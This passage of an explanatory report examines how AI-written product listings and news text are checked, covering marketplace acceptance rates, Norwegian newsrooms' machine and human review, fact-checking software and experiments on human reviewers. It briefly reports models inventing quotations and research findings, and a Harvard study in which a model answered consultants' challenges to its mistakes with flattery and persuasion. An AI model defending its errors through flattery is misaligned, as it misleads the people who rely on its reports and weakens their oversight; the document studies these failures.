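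However, models may exaggerate the stereotypes. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, gave five models the Amazon purchases of about 3,400 Americans and asked them to guess each buyer's gender. Women had bought vehicle lift kits and DVD players more often than men, but all the models associated these with men. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes made their guesses less certain but did not remove the pattern.

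### What an acceptance rate shows

Amazon and eBay leave the final check to the seller. Amazon's *Use generative AI to automate product listing creation* recommends that sellers review the text thoroughly, and eBay tells them they remain responsible for its accuracy. Because sellers approve the text, eBay does not label it for shoppers as AI-written, according to Digital Commerce 360.

The companies have published several figures on how often sellers accept what the tools write:

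- At eBay, about 30% of sellers who were offered the tool used it, and 95% of those accepted at least part of the description.
- At Amazon, when more than 100,000 sellers had used the tools, they were accepting suggested attributes nearly 80% of the time with minimal edits, as Amazon reported.
- Amazon later said that more than 900,000 sellers had used the tools and were accepting the text with little or no editing about 90% of the time.

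These figures show that sellers find the tools convenient, but not that the text is accurate, since a seller who reads every word and finds no mistake counts the same as one who clicks "accept" without looking. The rise from 80% to 90% could mean that the text got better or that sellers stopped checking, and the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Both companies also want more sellers to use their tools.

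If the error rate is known, the share of drafts published unchanged gives an upper limit on the share of faulty drafts that sellers correct. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and sellers publish 900 unchanged. They can have corrected at most 100 of the 200 faulty drafts, or half. Amazon's 90% acceptance rate can't be used this way because it includes lightly edited text, and correcting "4GB" to "12GB" is a light edit.

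The time sellers spend is more revealing. In Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI*, Michael Gore, who sells personalised glassware, says he redid a catalogue of more than a thousand listings in hours instead of weeks. Even if the work took three eight-hour days, he averaged less than a minute and a half per listing. That may be enough for similar glasses he knows well, but not for a thousand different electrical products. Another seller on Amazon's site still spends up to 15 minutes on a listing that used to take an hour.

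Some sellers evidently don't read the text they publish. Contentserv, a software vendor, describes products on Amazon whose titles are chatbot refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". Nobody at Amazon can have looked at these titles before they went online either. Such listings are easy to search for, unlike those where a seller approved a description without reading it and it named the wrong material.

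Amazon has made seller review optional for existing listings. It told sellers that AI would generate missing attributes and improve titles and descriptions, and that they could review and edit the changes "if desired". PYMNTS reports in *Wayfair Uses AI to Catch and Correct Bad Product Listings* (2026) that Wayfair, a furniture retailer with about 30 million items, has an AI system that corrects product details automatically.

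Amazon's Catalog AI also relies on software instead of human review. Automatic rules filter out bad text, and experiments with shoppers then show which versions sell more. The rules can catch a weight without a unit, but the experiments don't test whether the text is true, so a description that falsely calls a product waterproof might well outsell an accurate one.

### Do errors matter less in a shop?

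There is a good case that a seller's approval is enough review for an AI-written product description. Most products are cheap, buyers can see photos, and a customer who receives the wrong thing can send it back. Zhang, who spoke for eBay to Digital Commerce 360, said that its tool could be "a little flowery", but few people would be misled by a "stunning" necklace. TechRadar's *Etsy is finally cracking down on AI in product listings* reports that Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, now requires at least one photo of the actual item, so buyers can check its colour and shape.

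This argument works for errors that a buyer can see when the parcel arrives. If a dress is the wrong size, the buyer has to mail it back and the seller loses the sale. But nobody can see whether a child's nightdress is flame-resistant, a charger is safe to leave on overnight, or a biscuit contains traces of nuts. The buyer may discover these errors only through an injury, which a refund can't undo.

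Amazon says it may add "gluten-free" to relevant descriptions if a customer regularly searches for gluten-free products. That is useful if the information comes from the manufacturer. If a model wrongly guessed it to fill a blank, the false claim would appear mainly to people looking for gluten-free products, some of whom have coeliac disease and become ill from gluten.

Returns and complaints are also less useful as evidence of wrong descriptions if shops misrecord them. Morton (2026) reports in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse* that eBay's assistant steers buyers whose item was "not as described" towards saying they changed their minds. Those buyers risk losing their return protection, and eBay loses evidence that the description was wrong. Reviews are another source of such evidence. *PRAISE* (2025) describes a tool that compares customers' reviews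 with the seller's description and lists missing or contradictory details, although it can only help after some customers have bought the product.

A marketplace could make the seller's check much easier by marking every claim that did not come from the seller. The pride flag's seller would have had three made-up claims to confirm or delete, which might take half a minute. For safety, allergens and age limits, a marketplace could publish only what the seller or manufacturer entered.

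## Norwegian newsrooms that check every AI text, first by machine and then by people

Publishers rarely say how long they spend checking AI text before publication. Christoph Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations: Schibsted Media, which owns the country's largest newspaper, VG; Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in the same group; and Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in Røros. None had timed its checks, so the figures he published in November 2026 are staff estimates. Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help fund his research centre, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

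### Headlines at VG

VG publishes roughly 200 new articles a day. For each one, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details, and a second model checks the suggestion before a journalist sees it. In October, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. The journalist then checks the suggestions that passed, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

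The second model saves journalists from reading many bad suggestions. If VG's rejection rate is close to the average and the first model tries again after every rejection, it needs about 240 attempts to produce 200 accepted suggestions, and the second model discards the other 40.

We can't work out from the rejection rate what share of faulty suggestions the second model catches, though, because very different shares could produce the same one in six. If 15% of the attempts are faulty, the model could be rejecting all of those plus a few good ones. If 40% are faulty, it could be missing more than half of them, and 28% of the suggestions that reach a journalist would be faulty. VG could find out which case is closer to the truth by having people compare a sample of accepted suggestions with their articles.

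VG's journalists also use "Buddy Reader", a tool that comments on text they have written themselves, which VG (2026) describes on OpenAI's training site. A journalist pastes in a nearly finished story, and the tool points out repetition, suggests a clearer structure and explains difficult words. About half the newsroom uses it in a typical week. Journalists must check every suggestion, especially the explanations of words. This makes sense because a model can take a headline from the article but has to get a definition from its training.

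### Summaries at Bergens Tidende

Reporters at Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. For now the paper doesn't let AI write them, as Cleveland.com does, but a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter is responsible for checking it, and an editor checks it afterwards. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, gave Trattner these estimates:

| Step | Estimated time per story |
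|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the model's version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks the model's version | 1 to 2 minutes |

If an editor would also read a handwritten summary, the model saves the reporter one to five minutes a story, or roughly 15 to 90 minutes a day across the newspaper. If the editor's check is extra work, the slowest case loses time, because it takes four minutes of checking to avoid three minutes of writing.

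Vold guesses that about one summary in ten needs fixing, which would be one or two a day. The usual problem is clumsy grammar, or a summary that leaves out what the reporter considers the main point. He wrote that there were "almost never hallucinations", and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

Johanna Johansson, who works in Schibsted's AI unit, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She meant AI-generated content in general, while Vold was describing summaries of a text the reporter had just finished. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that a checker who knows the material may spot the remaining ones faster, but he can't separate the two effects. A third possibility is that some reporters skim the summaries and so notice few of the hallucinations.

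A mistake in the story, such as a witness's misspelled name, will also carry over into the summary, and the reporter will probably miss it again.

### Invented quotations at Fjell-Ljom

The newspaper Fjell-Ljom has used AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026 to summarise documents, rework press releases, draft articles, suggest headlines and answer legal questions about access to public records. Its two editors describe the results in an opinion article, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test") (Vold, 2026). The models did much of what the newspaper asked, but they also invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums of money, left out important context and drew conclusions more confidently than the sources justified.

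In one case the editors asked a language model to summarize the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary contained quotations, although the minutes had none. Their content wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. A reporter who had been at the meeting might have approved them because they matched what people there thought.

The editors reduced the problem by adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer. Models often miss errors in their own drafts, but this check is easier than most because the model can compare the quotations with the minutes. An ordinary text search for the quoted words would be more reliable. The editors write that they prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules can do the job, and this looks like such a case.

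According to the two editors, errors arose when the task was unclear, when the model lacked context, or when nobody had decided where a person must check. Their rule is that AI never makes an editorial decision, and a person has the last word whenever a task needs journalistic judgement or an error could do serious harm. Their rule is a little narrower than VG's, which requires a journalist to check everything.

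Fjell-Ljom runs models from the French company Mistral on its own computer, so confidential material stays in the building and the model changes only when the paper replaces it. A model tested through an online service in spring may behave differently in autumn. Local models are sometimes weaker, though. Fjell-Ljom also has no fixed set of test tasks to rerun after each change, so it can't say how much the extra step for quotations helped. The editors plan to build such a set.

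These three publishers may be more careful than most. Two mentors from the Norwegian association of local newspapers have visited about 60 newsrooms to help with AI. One mentor, Håvard Wannebo, says in *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* (Silvola, 2026) that he has come across serious cases of misuse. The mentors say their job is often to slow newsrooms down.

### How an automatic fact-checker works

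A model can compare a headline with its article in one step because the headline is short. Checking a longer draft usually requires software that works in three steps.

1. It splits the draft into claims that can each be right or wrong. "Kari Moen, mayor since 2023, wants to close two schools" contains three: that Moen is mayor, that she took office in 2023, and that she wants to close two schools.
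2. It looks for evidence on each claim, in a source document or on the web. A simple method ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight, so "Moen" counts for more than "schools".
3. A model reads the best passages and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it.

Each step can go wrong. If the draft says that Moen "may" close the schools and the software changes this to "will", it checks a claim the draft doesn't make. The search can miss a passage that gives the same fact in other words, such as "the mayor's plan would leave the valley with one primary". The model can also misread a passage that the search finds.

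Even when all three steps work, the software can't notice what the draft leaves out, because there is no claim to look up.

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on reviews of scientific papers. A model inserted unsupported statements into human-written reviews, and checkers had to find them using the paper as evidence. Four specialised checkers did about as well as guessing at telling whether a review contained any invented claims, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. General-purpose language models did better. One that could search the paper and had a few worked examples classified 82% of individual sentences correctly and scored 0.61.

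This was a very hard test because the evidence for one sentence in a review may be spread over a methods section, a table and an appendix, and reviewers mix facts with opinions that no source can confirm. A 100-word summary of a 600-word news story should be much easier to check. But the result shows the risk a publisher takes when it buys a fact-checker built for one kind of text and uses it on another.

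### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can measure a checker's catch rate by planting errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to nine set-ups of general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper, such as the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested flawed chains of reasoning, also found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to spot.

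The 71% depends on how hard the errors were to find. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made subtler ones. The cost is more informative. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, or four cents for each error it found, while one commercial tool cost almost $9 per error.

But GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and most were not about the planted errors. Litvak didn't check whether they were right. An editor who needed a minute for each would spend about 51 minutes per paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) suggests that many such comments could be false alarms. It asked three older open models whether published journal articles contained "clear errors". One answered yes for almost every article, and the answers depended much more on the model than on the journal.

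Researchers at Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper publisher, ran a test that is closer to what an editor does. For *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026), they went through 234 corrections that Nikkei had printed. The largest group was wrong names, with 57 cases, such as Washington State for Oregon. Other errors included a price given per barrel instead of per gallon, and two tons instead of 20,000. They then put 1,100 errors of these kinds into older articles and asked models to mark the wrong words.

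GPT-5.4 marked 39% of the wrong words, and 79% of the words it marked were wrong. The usual way to combine the two figures, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × 0.787 × 0.388 / (0.787 + 0.388) = 0.52

It did best when something else in the article contradicted the error. It was also good at catching mistakes of scale that common sense can spot, such as a weight of 635 grams for the world's heaviest person. It did much worse when catching the error required knowing a particular fact.

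On 147 errors that Nikkei had actually printed, the F1 score fell to 17%. Iwamoto and colleagues think that real errors require more background knowledge. Nikkei's editors had also presumably removed the easy ones before publication. The model had to work from memory because the test didn't allow it to look anything up. A newsroom that wants a model to catch wrong names should give it the reporter's notes or access to a search engine.

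The instructions given to a model also affect how many errors it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 computer science papers, nearly all of which contradicted something else in the same paper. Two older open models found 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review. Adding an instruction to compare the numbers in the summary with the results and the tables raised this to 22.2%, but the models still missed nearly four in five errors. Both models also gave the clearly rejected papers an average score of about 7 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.4. About half the reviews written without access to the papers' figures described the figures anyway.

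### When two models make the same mistake

VG's arrangement relies on the second model noticing what the first got wrong. Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 20% get through. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses these two limits to describe how often a pair of models will wrongly agree. In between, the share of errors that both miss is

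both miss = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The study measured a correlation of 0.25 between models that judged the same claims. With that value, 8% of errors get past both checkers, twice as many as if they were independent. The second checker is still worth having, since one alone would miss 20%.

Models share mistakes partly because they learn from much of the same web, including its myths. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so choosing more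 accurate models doesn't necessarily make a better pair.

Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The gain may have come from adding a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The comparison is less certain because Song had no raw output for the same-model reviews, only records transcribed by another session.

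Litvak's results are similar. Running a model three times on the same paper revealed no additional errors, but combining the general-purpose models raised the number found from 71 to 91.

Different models' errors can also overlap fairly little. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged whether AI agents had met a list of requirements. On average, only 16% to 21% of their errors overlapped. GPT-5.4, for example, tended to be too strict on coding tasks, where it treated optional conditions as compulsory. False beliefs that models share matter less in this kind of work, because the checker has the evidence in front of it. VG's second model likewise has the article in front of it when it checks a headline, so it probably catches more errors than a similar model would if it checked obscure dates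 from memory.

### Whether the check costs more than it saves

Felix Simon, who studies AI in news at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, argues in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that AI's selling point is scale, and that having a person approve every output limits that scale. People who are tired or short of time may also approve whatever the system gives them. Simon calls human review necessary, but doubts that it solves much by itself.

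Quartz, a business site that mostly rewrites other outlets' stories, left little time for checking when it used AI to publish at scale. On one day in October, its one AI-assisted reporter published at least 52 articles, which allowed only about nine minutes for each. Waugh puts the reporter's output at about 20,000 words a day, so the average article would have about 385 words and take a minute and a half to read. To check a rewrite, the reporter would also have to read the original, which might take another three minutes. That would leave less than five minutes to find the story, prompt the model, correct the draft and publish it. The articles that day covered dog breeds for children, drug research, the stock market and cybersecurity, and few people know all of those subjects well enough to spot a wrong figure at a glance.

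In April, Sam Illingworth, who researches poetry and science communication, asked Claude to summarise one of his own papers. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a study of poetry workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It didn't look at memory, and 27% appears nowhere in it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) says he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone if someone else had written the paper. He now asks for the original source of anything he wants to repeat, which takes about two minutes.

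If each claim takes two minutes to check, the Quartz reporter could check four per article, with no time left for other work. Checking an article with ten claims would take 20 minutes, and a practised writer might have rewritten the story by hand in that time. Illingworth needed no time to check, because he already knew what the paper said.

This is Trattner's answer to the objection. The cost of a check depends mainly on how close the checker is to the original work. In rough terms,

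time saved per text = writing time − checking time − (share needing a fix × time per fix)

Suppose that at Bergens Tidende a summary takes four minutes to write by hand, an AI-written one takes one minute to check, and one in ten of those needs a two-minute fix. The paper then saves an average of 4 − 1 − 0.2 = 2.8 minutes per summary. A checker who had never read the story would have to read the whole article first, which would take perhaps four or five minutes and erase the saving.

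Surveys of office workers fit this explanation but don't prove it. Trattner cites one by the software company Workday, in which nearly 40% of the time that AI saved was lost to rework, and one by BetterUp and Stanford University, in which each piece of polished but useless AI work took its recipient nearly two hours to deal with. Both rely on people's own estimates and concern longer documents than a news summary. Even the Workday figure leaves more than 60% of the saving intact, so it doesn't show that checking takes more time than AI saves.

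Trattner's answer suits some uses of AI better than others. Reporters can quickly check a summary of their own story, or an article that a model wrote from their notes, as at Cleveland.com. Background that the model added, or a rewrite of another outlet's report, takes a lot of work to check. Quartz would need to publish far fewer articles or have far more people to check them.

The machine check is so cheap that it makes sense to run it first, as VG does. But journalists may relax when they know software has already approved a suggestion. Suppose a journalist working alone catches 90% of errors, so 10% get through. If a second model first catches 70%, and the journalist becomes less careful and catches only 60% of the rest, then 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% get through, slightly more than without the machine check. The Norwegian newsrooms have no figures showing whether this happens to them. Researchers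 have studied this effect in experiments with people who check drafts they did not write.

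## Experiments on people who check AI drafts

Researchers also plant errors to test how well people check AI text, in much the same way as they test software.

### What helps people spot a wrong answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) paid 162 American adults to check a model's answers to questions about three popular science articles. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% were plausible but false answers that the researchers had told the model to write. One article described a Scottish project that fed carrion to predators to keep them away from the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct answer was that this had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%, and the false one was that breeding success had risen by 35%.

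A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a search program had ranked closest to the answer, and the rest read an explanation by a second model. The researchers report each group's accuracy (the share of answers it judged correctly) and its acceptance rate, and the catch rate follows from these. If people accept a share c of the right answers and a share m of the wrong ones, then

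acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3m

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − m)

The group with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers and judged 80.8% correctly. The difference between these shares, 0.057, equals 0.6m − 0.3, where m is the share of wrong answers the group missed. The group therefore missed about 60% of the wrong answers.

| What people could consult | Average time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
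|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs from it | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

The people who read explanations were just as confident as the others. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because 70% of the answers were right and they rejected hardly any of those. Someone who evaluates a checking tool by overall accuracy could therefore miss that it halves the share of errors people catch. The groups differed little on short answers such as a location, and much more on lists and summaries.

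The test somewhat disadvantaged explanations, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. A model instructed to look for mistakes would probably have helped more. Still, people who ask a chatbot about its own draft may get a similar defense of it. Axios describes a Harvard study in which a model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques when consultants challenged its mistakes.

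The catch rates also describe only people who looked at the evidence. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which a participant had not opened the aid often enough, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to do so. Few publishers can be sure their reviewers open the source.

The result suggests that when newsrooms check a draft with software before a person reads it, the software should show the relevant passage and leave the verdict to the editor. This will cause some false alarms, because three paragraphs don't always contain the evidence, but an editor can resolve them by opening the full article.

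### Doctors, journalists and a missing test of editors

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in AI drafts and measured how many of them professional editors catch. The closest evidence comes from doctors, who also sign off on text that a model has drafted.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by a model. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the errors were still there when the physician "sent" the reply. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians did not deal with the errors adequately. If that range covers the four errors, 25% to 35% of the physicians caught each one. The lay participants with the full article did more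 than twice as well, but they knew that their job was to find wrong answers, while the physicians were answering patients.

Six emergency physicians did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but these may not have mattered much, because the physicians left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote notes on the same cases by hand.

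*For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites the most encouraging result, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinician usually said or heard what these notes record, so the reviewer can check them against memory. A reporter checking a summary of their own story has the same advantage. The paper warns that people, too, find omissions harder to spot than wrong statements.

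In a 14-week field study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed five journalism students as they turned news articles into short videos. A tool built on GPT-4 suggested characters and wrote scripts, and a faculty member acted as editor. The students reported rewriting about half of each script, and 16 of their 26 videos were published. But they often kept the tool's excessively cheerful language and meaningless phrases, and the editor's criticism was essential for catching these. The study did not measure what share of the tool's errors people caught.

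In a separate four-week study, two professional television journalists using the tool also accepted poor suggestions. Wang and colleagues explain that journalists know how to report but not how to make this kind of video, so they treat the AI as the expert. If so, good reporters may still review drafts on unfamiliar subjects poorly. But a study of two people is too small to show this, and the faults were mostly in the writing, not the facts.

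### People change fluent text less

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people who had studied computer science to edit abstracts of papers in the field. Some edited the original abstracts, and others edited abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Relevant extracts from the paper appeared next to each abstract. Each person edited three abstracts, one of which was picked at random, and could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it.

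When the editors did not know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, they changed about 310 characters in the human abstracts and 245 in the AI ones. In a regression, the difference was 63 characters, or roughly ten words. Editors rated the AI abstracts as more readable, and the more readable they found a text, the less they changed. Editors with doctorates instead changed the AI abstracts more.

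Light editing may have been the right choice, since reviewers accepted similar shares of the edited AI abstracts (71%) and the human ones (73%). The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether the editors missed any. It does suggest that people are less inclined to change smooth writing, and if a smooth sentence contains a false number, nothing else about it would prompt them to check.

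Labeling an abstract as AI-written did not make people edit it more. They changed 211 characters on average, slightly fewer than without the label, though the difference could be chance. Reviewers accepted 77% of these abstracts, against 71% without the label, but the evidence for that increase is also weak (p = 0.08). The label "human-written" had a clearer effect, reducing changes from 310 characters to 248, perhaps because people hesitate to rewrite a colleague's work. A newsroom that marks drafts as AI-written should therefore not assume that editors will check them more thoroughly.

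### Why people accept what they could have checked

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an AI's answer, checking it and acting on it. An editor who relies too much on an AI draft may doubt a quotation but print it anyway because the deadline is close, or may search for it, find a similar one and stop looking. All 18 experiments in their review examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they checked its answers.

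*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. Of the respondents, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. "Some of the time" may mean one answer in twenty, and people tend to overstate good habits. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred advice to check the results.

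General warnings don't seem to work well either. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. But in another experiment, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail found more of its errors in three kinds of task. A newsroom could tell its editors that the model invents quotations, as the Cleveland newsroom has learned, instead of telling them to be careful.

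The review also supports the main result of Irons and colleagues. In earlier experiments, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried forcing people to think before accepting an AI draft. They had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI tool that showed its plan along with the draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to answer a question about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to work out what would happen if one step of the plan were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

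The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not make the task feel harder. Asking both questions did not help more and may have helped less. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more useful, so a publisher that chooses its review procedure based on staff preference could pick the less effective one.

A question about assumptions might have helped with the Berlingske summary that contained invented experts. The plan for that task would have assumed that the earlier article was in the prompt, and a journalist who had to write this down might have checked and found that it wasn't. The question would be less useful for catching a wrong birth date, because the plan would look the same whether the date was right or wrong.

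Supervision also affects whether people check. Axios reports on a March 2026 paper about service workers who did not validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Staff who never hear about the mistakes they miss have little reason to look for them.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As models improve, reviewers find fewer errors, which gives them less reason to keep looking. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading a draft is different from searching an image, but there is reason to expect that reviewers will also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

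In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who had the full article caught 74% of the wrong answers and rejected 9% of the right ones. At those rates, if 300 of 1,000 answers were wrong, they would correctly flag about 220 and wrongly flag about 64, so nearly four flags in five would be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 were wrong, they would correctly flag about 7 and wrongly flag about 90, so one flag in 13 would be correct.

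At 46 seconds per answer, they would find an error every three and a half minutes in the first case and every hour and three-quarters in the second. Reviewers in the second case learn that most of their doubts are unfounded and start to flag only what looks obviously wrong. This saves time and reduces false alarms, but they also catch a smaller share of the errors.

Some over-reliance is therefore reasonable from the reviewer's point of view, because checking takes effort. If 99 drafts in 100 are right, checking a draft usually gains the reviewer nothing, while the one wrong draft mostly harms readers and the people named in it.

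### Invented references that passed peer review

Scientific journals provide a large field test of human review, because experts check most papers before publication. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 97 million references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a study in *The Lancet*. They found more than 4,000 invented references in nearly 3,000 papers, according to *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026).

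| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

People also invent sources, so not all of these references came from language models, but AI is the most likely cause of a tenfold rise in about three years. Most of the papers contained only one or two, which suggests carelessness rather than fraud. Topaz started the audit after an AI tool he used to polish a paper inserted an invented reference without his noticing. He develops AI applications for health care, so he knew the risk. The journal caught the reference before publication.

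A catch rate can't be calculated from the audit, because nobody knows how many invented references journals removed from submitted papers. The papers had about 39 references each, so in early 2026 there was only one affected paper for roughly every 11,000 published references. No reviewer will look up that many by hand, but software can. Some journals use it, though Bove reports that practice varies widely.

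Publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. They may not have ignored all of these papers, since a journal may reasonably correct a paper with one bad reference instead of retracting it. But Topaz is concerned that later reviews and medical guidelines will build on such papers.

The audit also counted only invented references. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, point out that citing real papers for claims they don't support can also distort risk estimates and treatment recommendations. If journals resemble Wiki Education's flagged articles, where failed verification was about ten times as common as invented references, papers that miscite real sources outnumber the 3,000 that the audit found.

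### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 drafts, 10% of them contain an error, and a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones. The reviewer corrects 70 of the 100 faulty drafts, and the other 30 go online. The 70% is an illustration, a little below what the lay participants achieved with the full article and at least twice what the physicians achieved.

A second reviewer who also catches 70% of faulty drafts reads the same drafts. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the second catches 70% of the 30 that the first missed, which is 21, and 9 faulty drafts get through. Together, the two reviewers catch 91%.

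Reviewers' misses are usually related, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the 100 errors are visible to anyone who reads the draft, such as a chatbot's remark left in the text, and both reviewers catch all 50. The other half are errors like a wrong founding date, which reviewers can find only by checking the source, and each reviewer catches 40% of those. Each reviewer still catches 50 + 20 = 70 errors, but the 30 that the first reviewer misses are all hard ones. The second reviewer catches 40% of them, or 12, and leaves 18.

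| Second reviewer | Faulty drafts that go online |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Misses unrelated to the first reviewer's | 9 |
| Correlation of 0.25 between the misses | 14 |
| Half of the errors hard for both | 18 |
| Misses exactly the same errors | 30 |

Researchers measured the correlation of 0.25 between two models that judged the same claims. There is no equally good figure for two people, who may share a deadline, an education and the habit of not opening sources. For example, three peer reviewers who are experts on a disease might each read a paper closely but skip the reference list, in which case adding the third reviewer would not help catch invented references.

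It therefore makes sense to give the second reviewer a different job. In the example with 50 hard errors, the first reviewer misses 30. If the second reviewer compares every claim with its source instead of reading for sense, and catches 90% of the remaining errors, 3 get through. Two reviewers may catch more errors if each does half of the checks thoroughly than if both read the whole draft.

Suppose the model in this calculation improves, so that errors fall from 10% of drafts to 1%, and the reviewer gets bored and now catches only 40% of them. Six faulty drafts go online instead of 30, so readers are better off even though the review is worse. But the reviewer has read 1,000 drafts to correct four. At two minutes each, that is more than eight hours per error caught, compared with 29 minutes before. The publisher might get more from thoroughly checking a few hundred risky drafts, such as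 those with quotations or unfamiliar names, than from quickly checking all of them.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on slant usually study people as they write with a model's help, before a draft is finished. A writer who accepts or rejects each suggestion is also reviewing the text, and may be the only person who does.

Researchers had already found that a model's suggestions affect the tone of what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender stereotypes in suggested text, describes work by Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote more positive reviews with a model that leaned positive and more negative ones with a model that leaned negative. It also cites a study in which Indian writers who used an AI system described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exoticised terms. Longer suggestions seem to influence people more than short ones,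 which is a reason to worry about complete drafts.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on opinions, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others had a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts.

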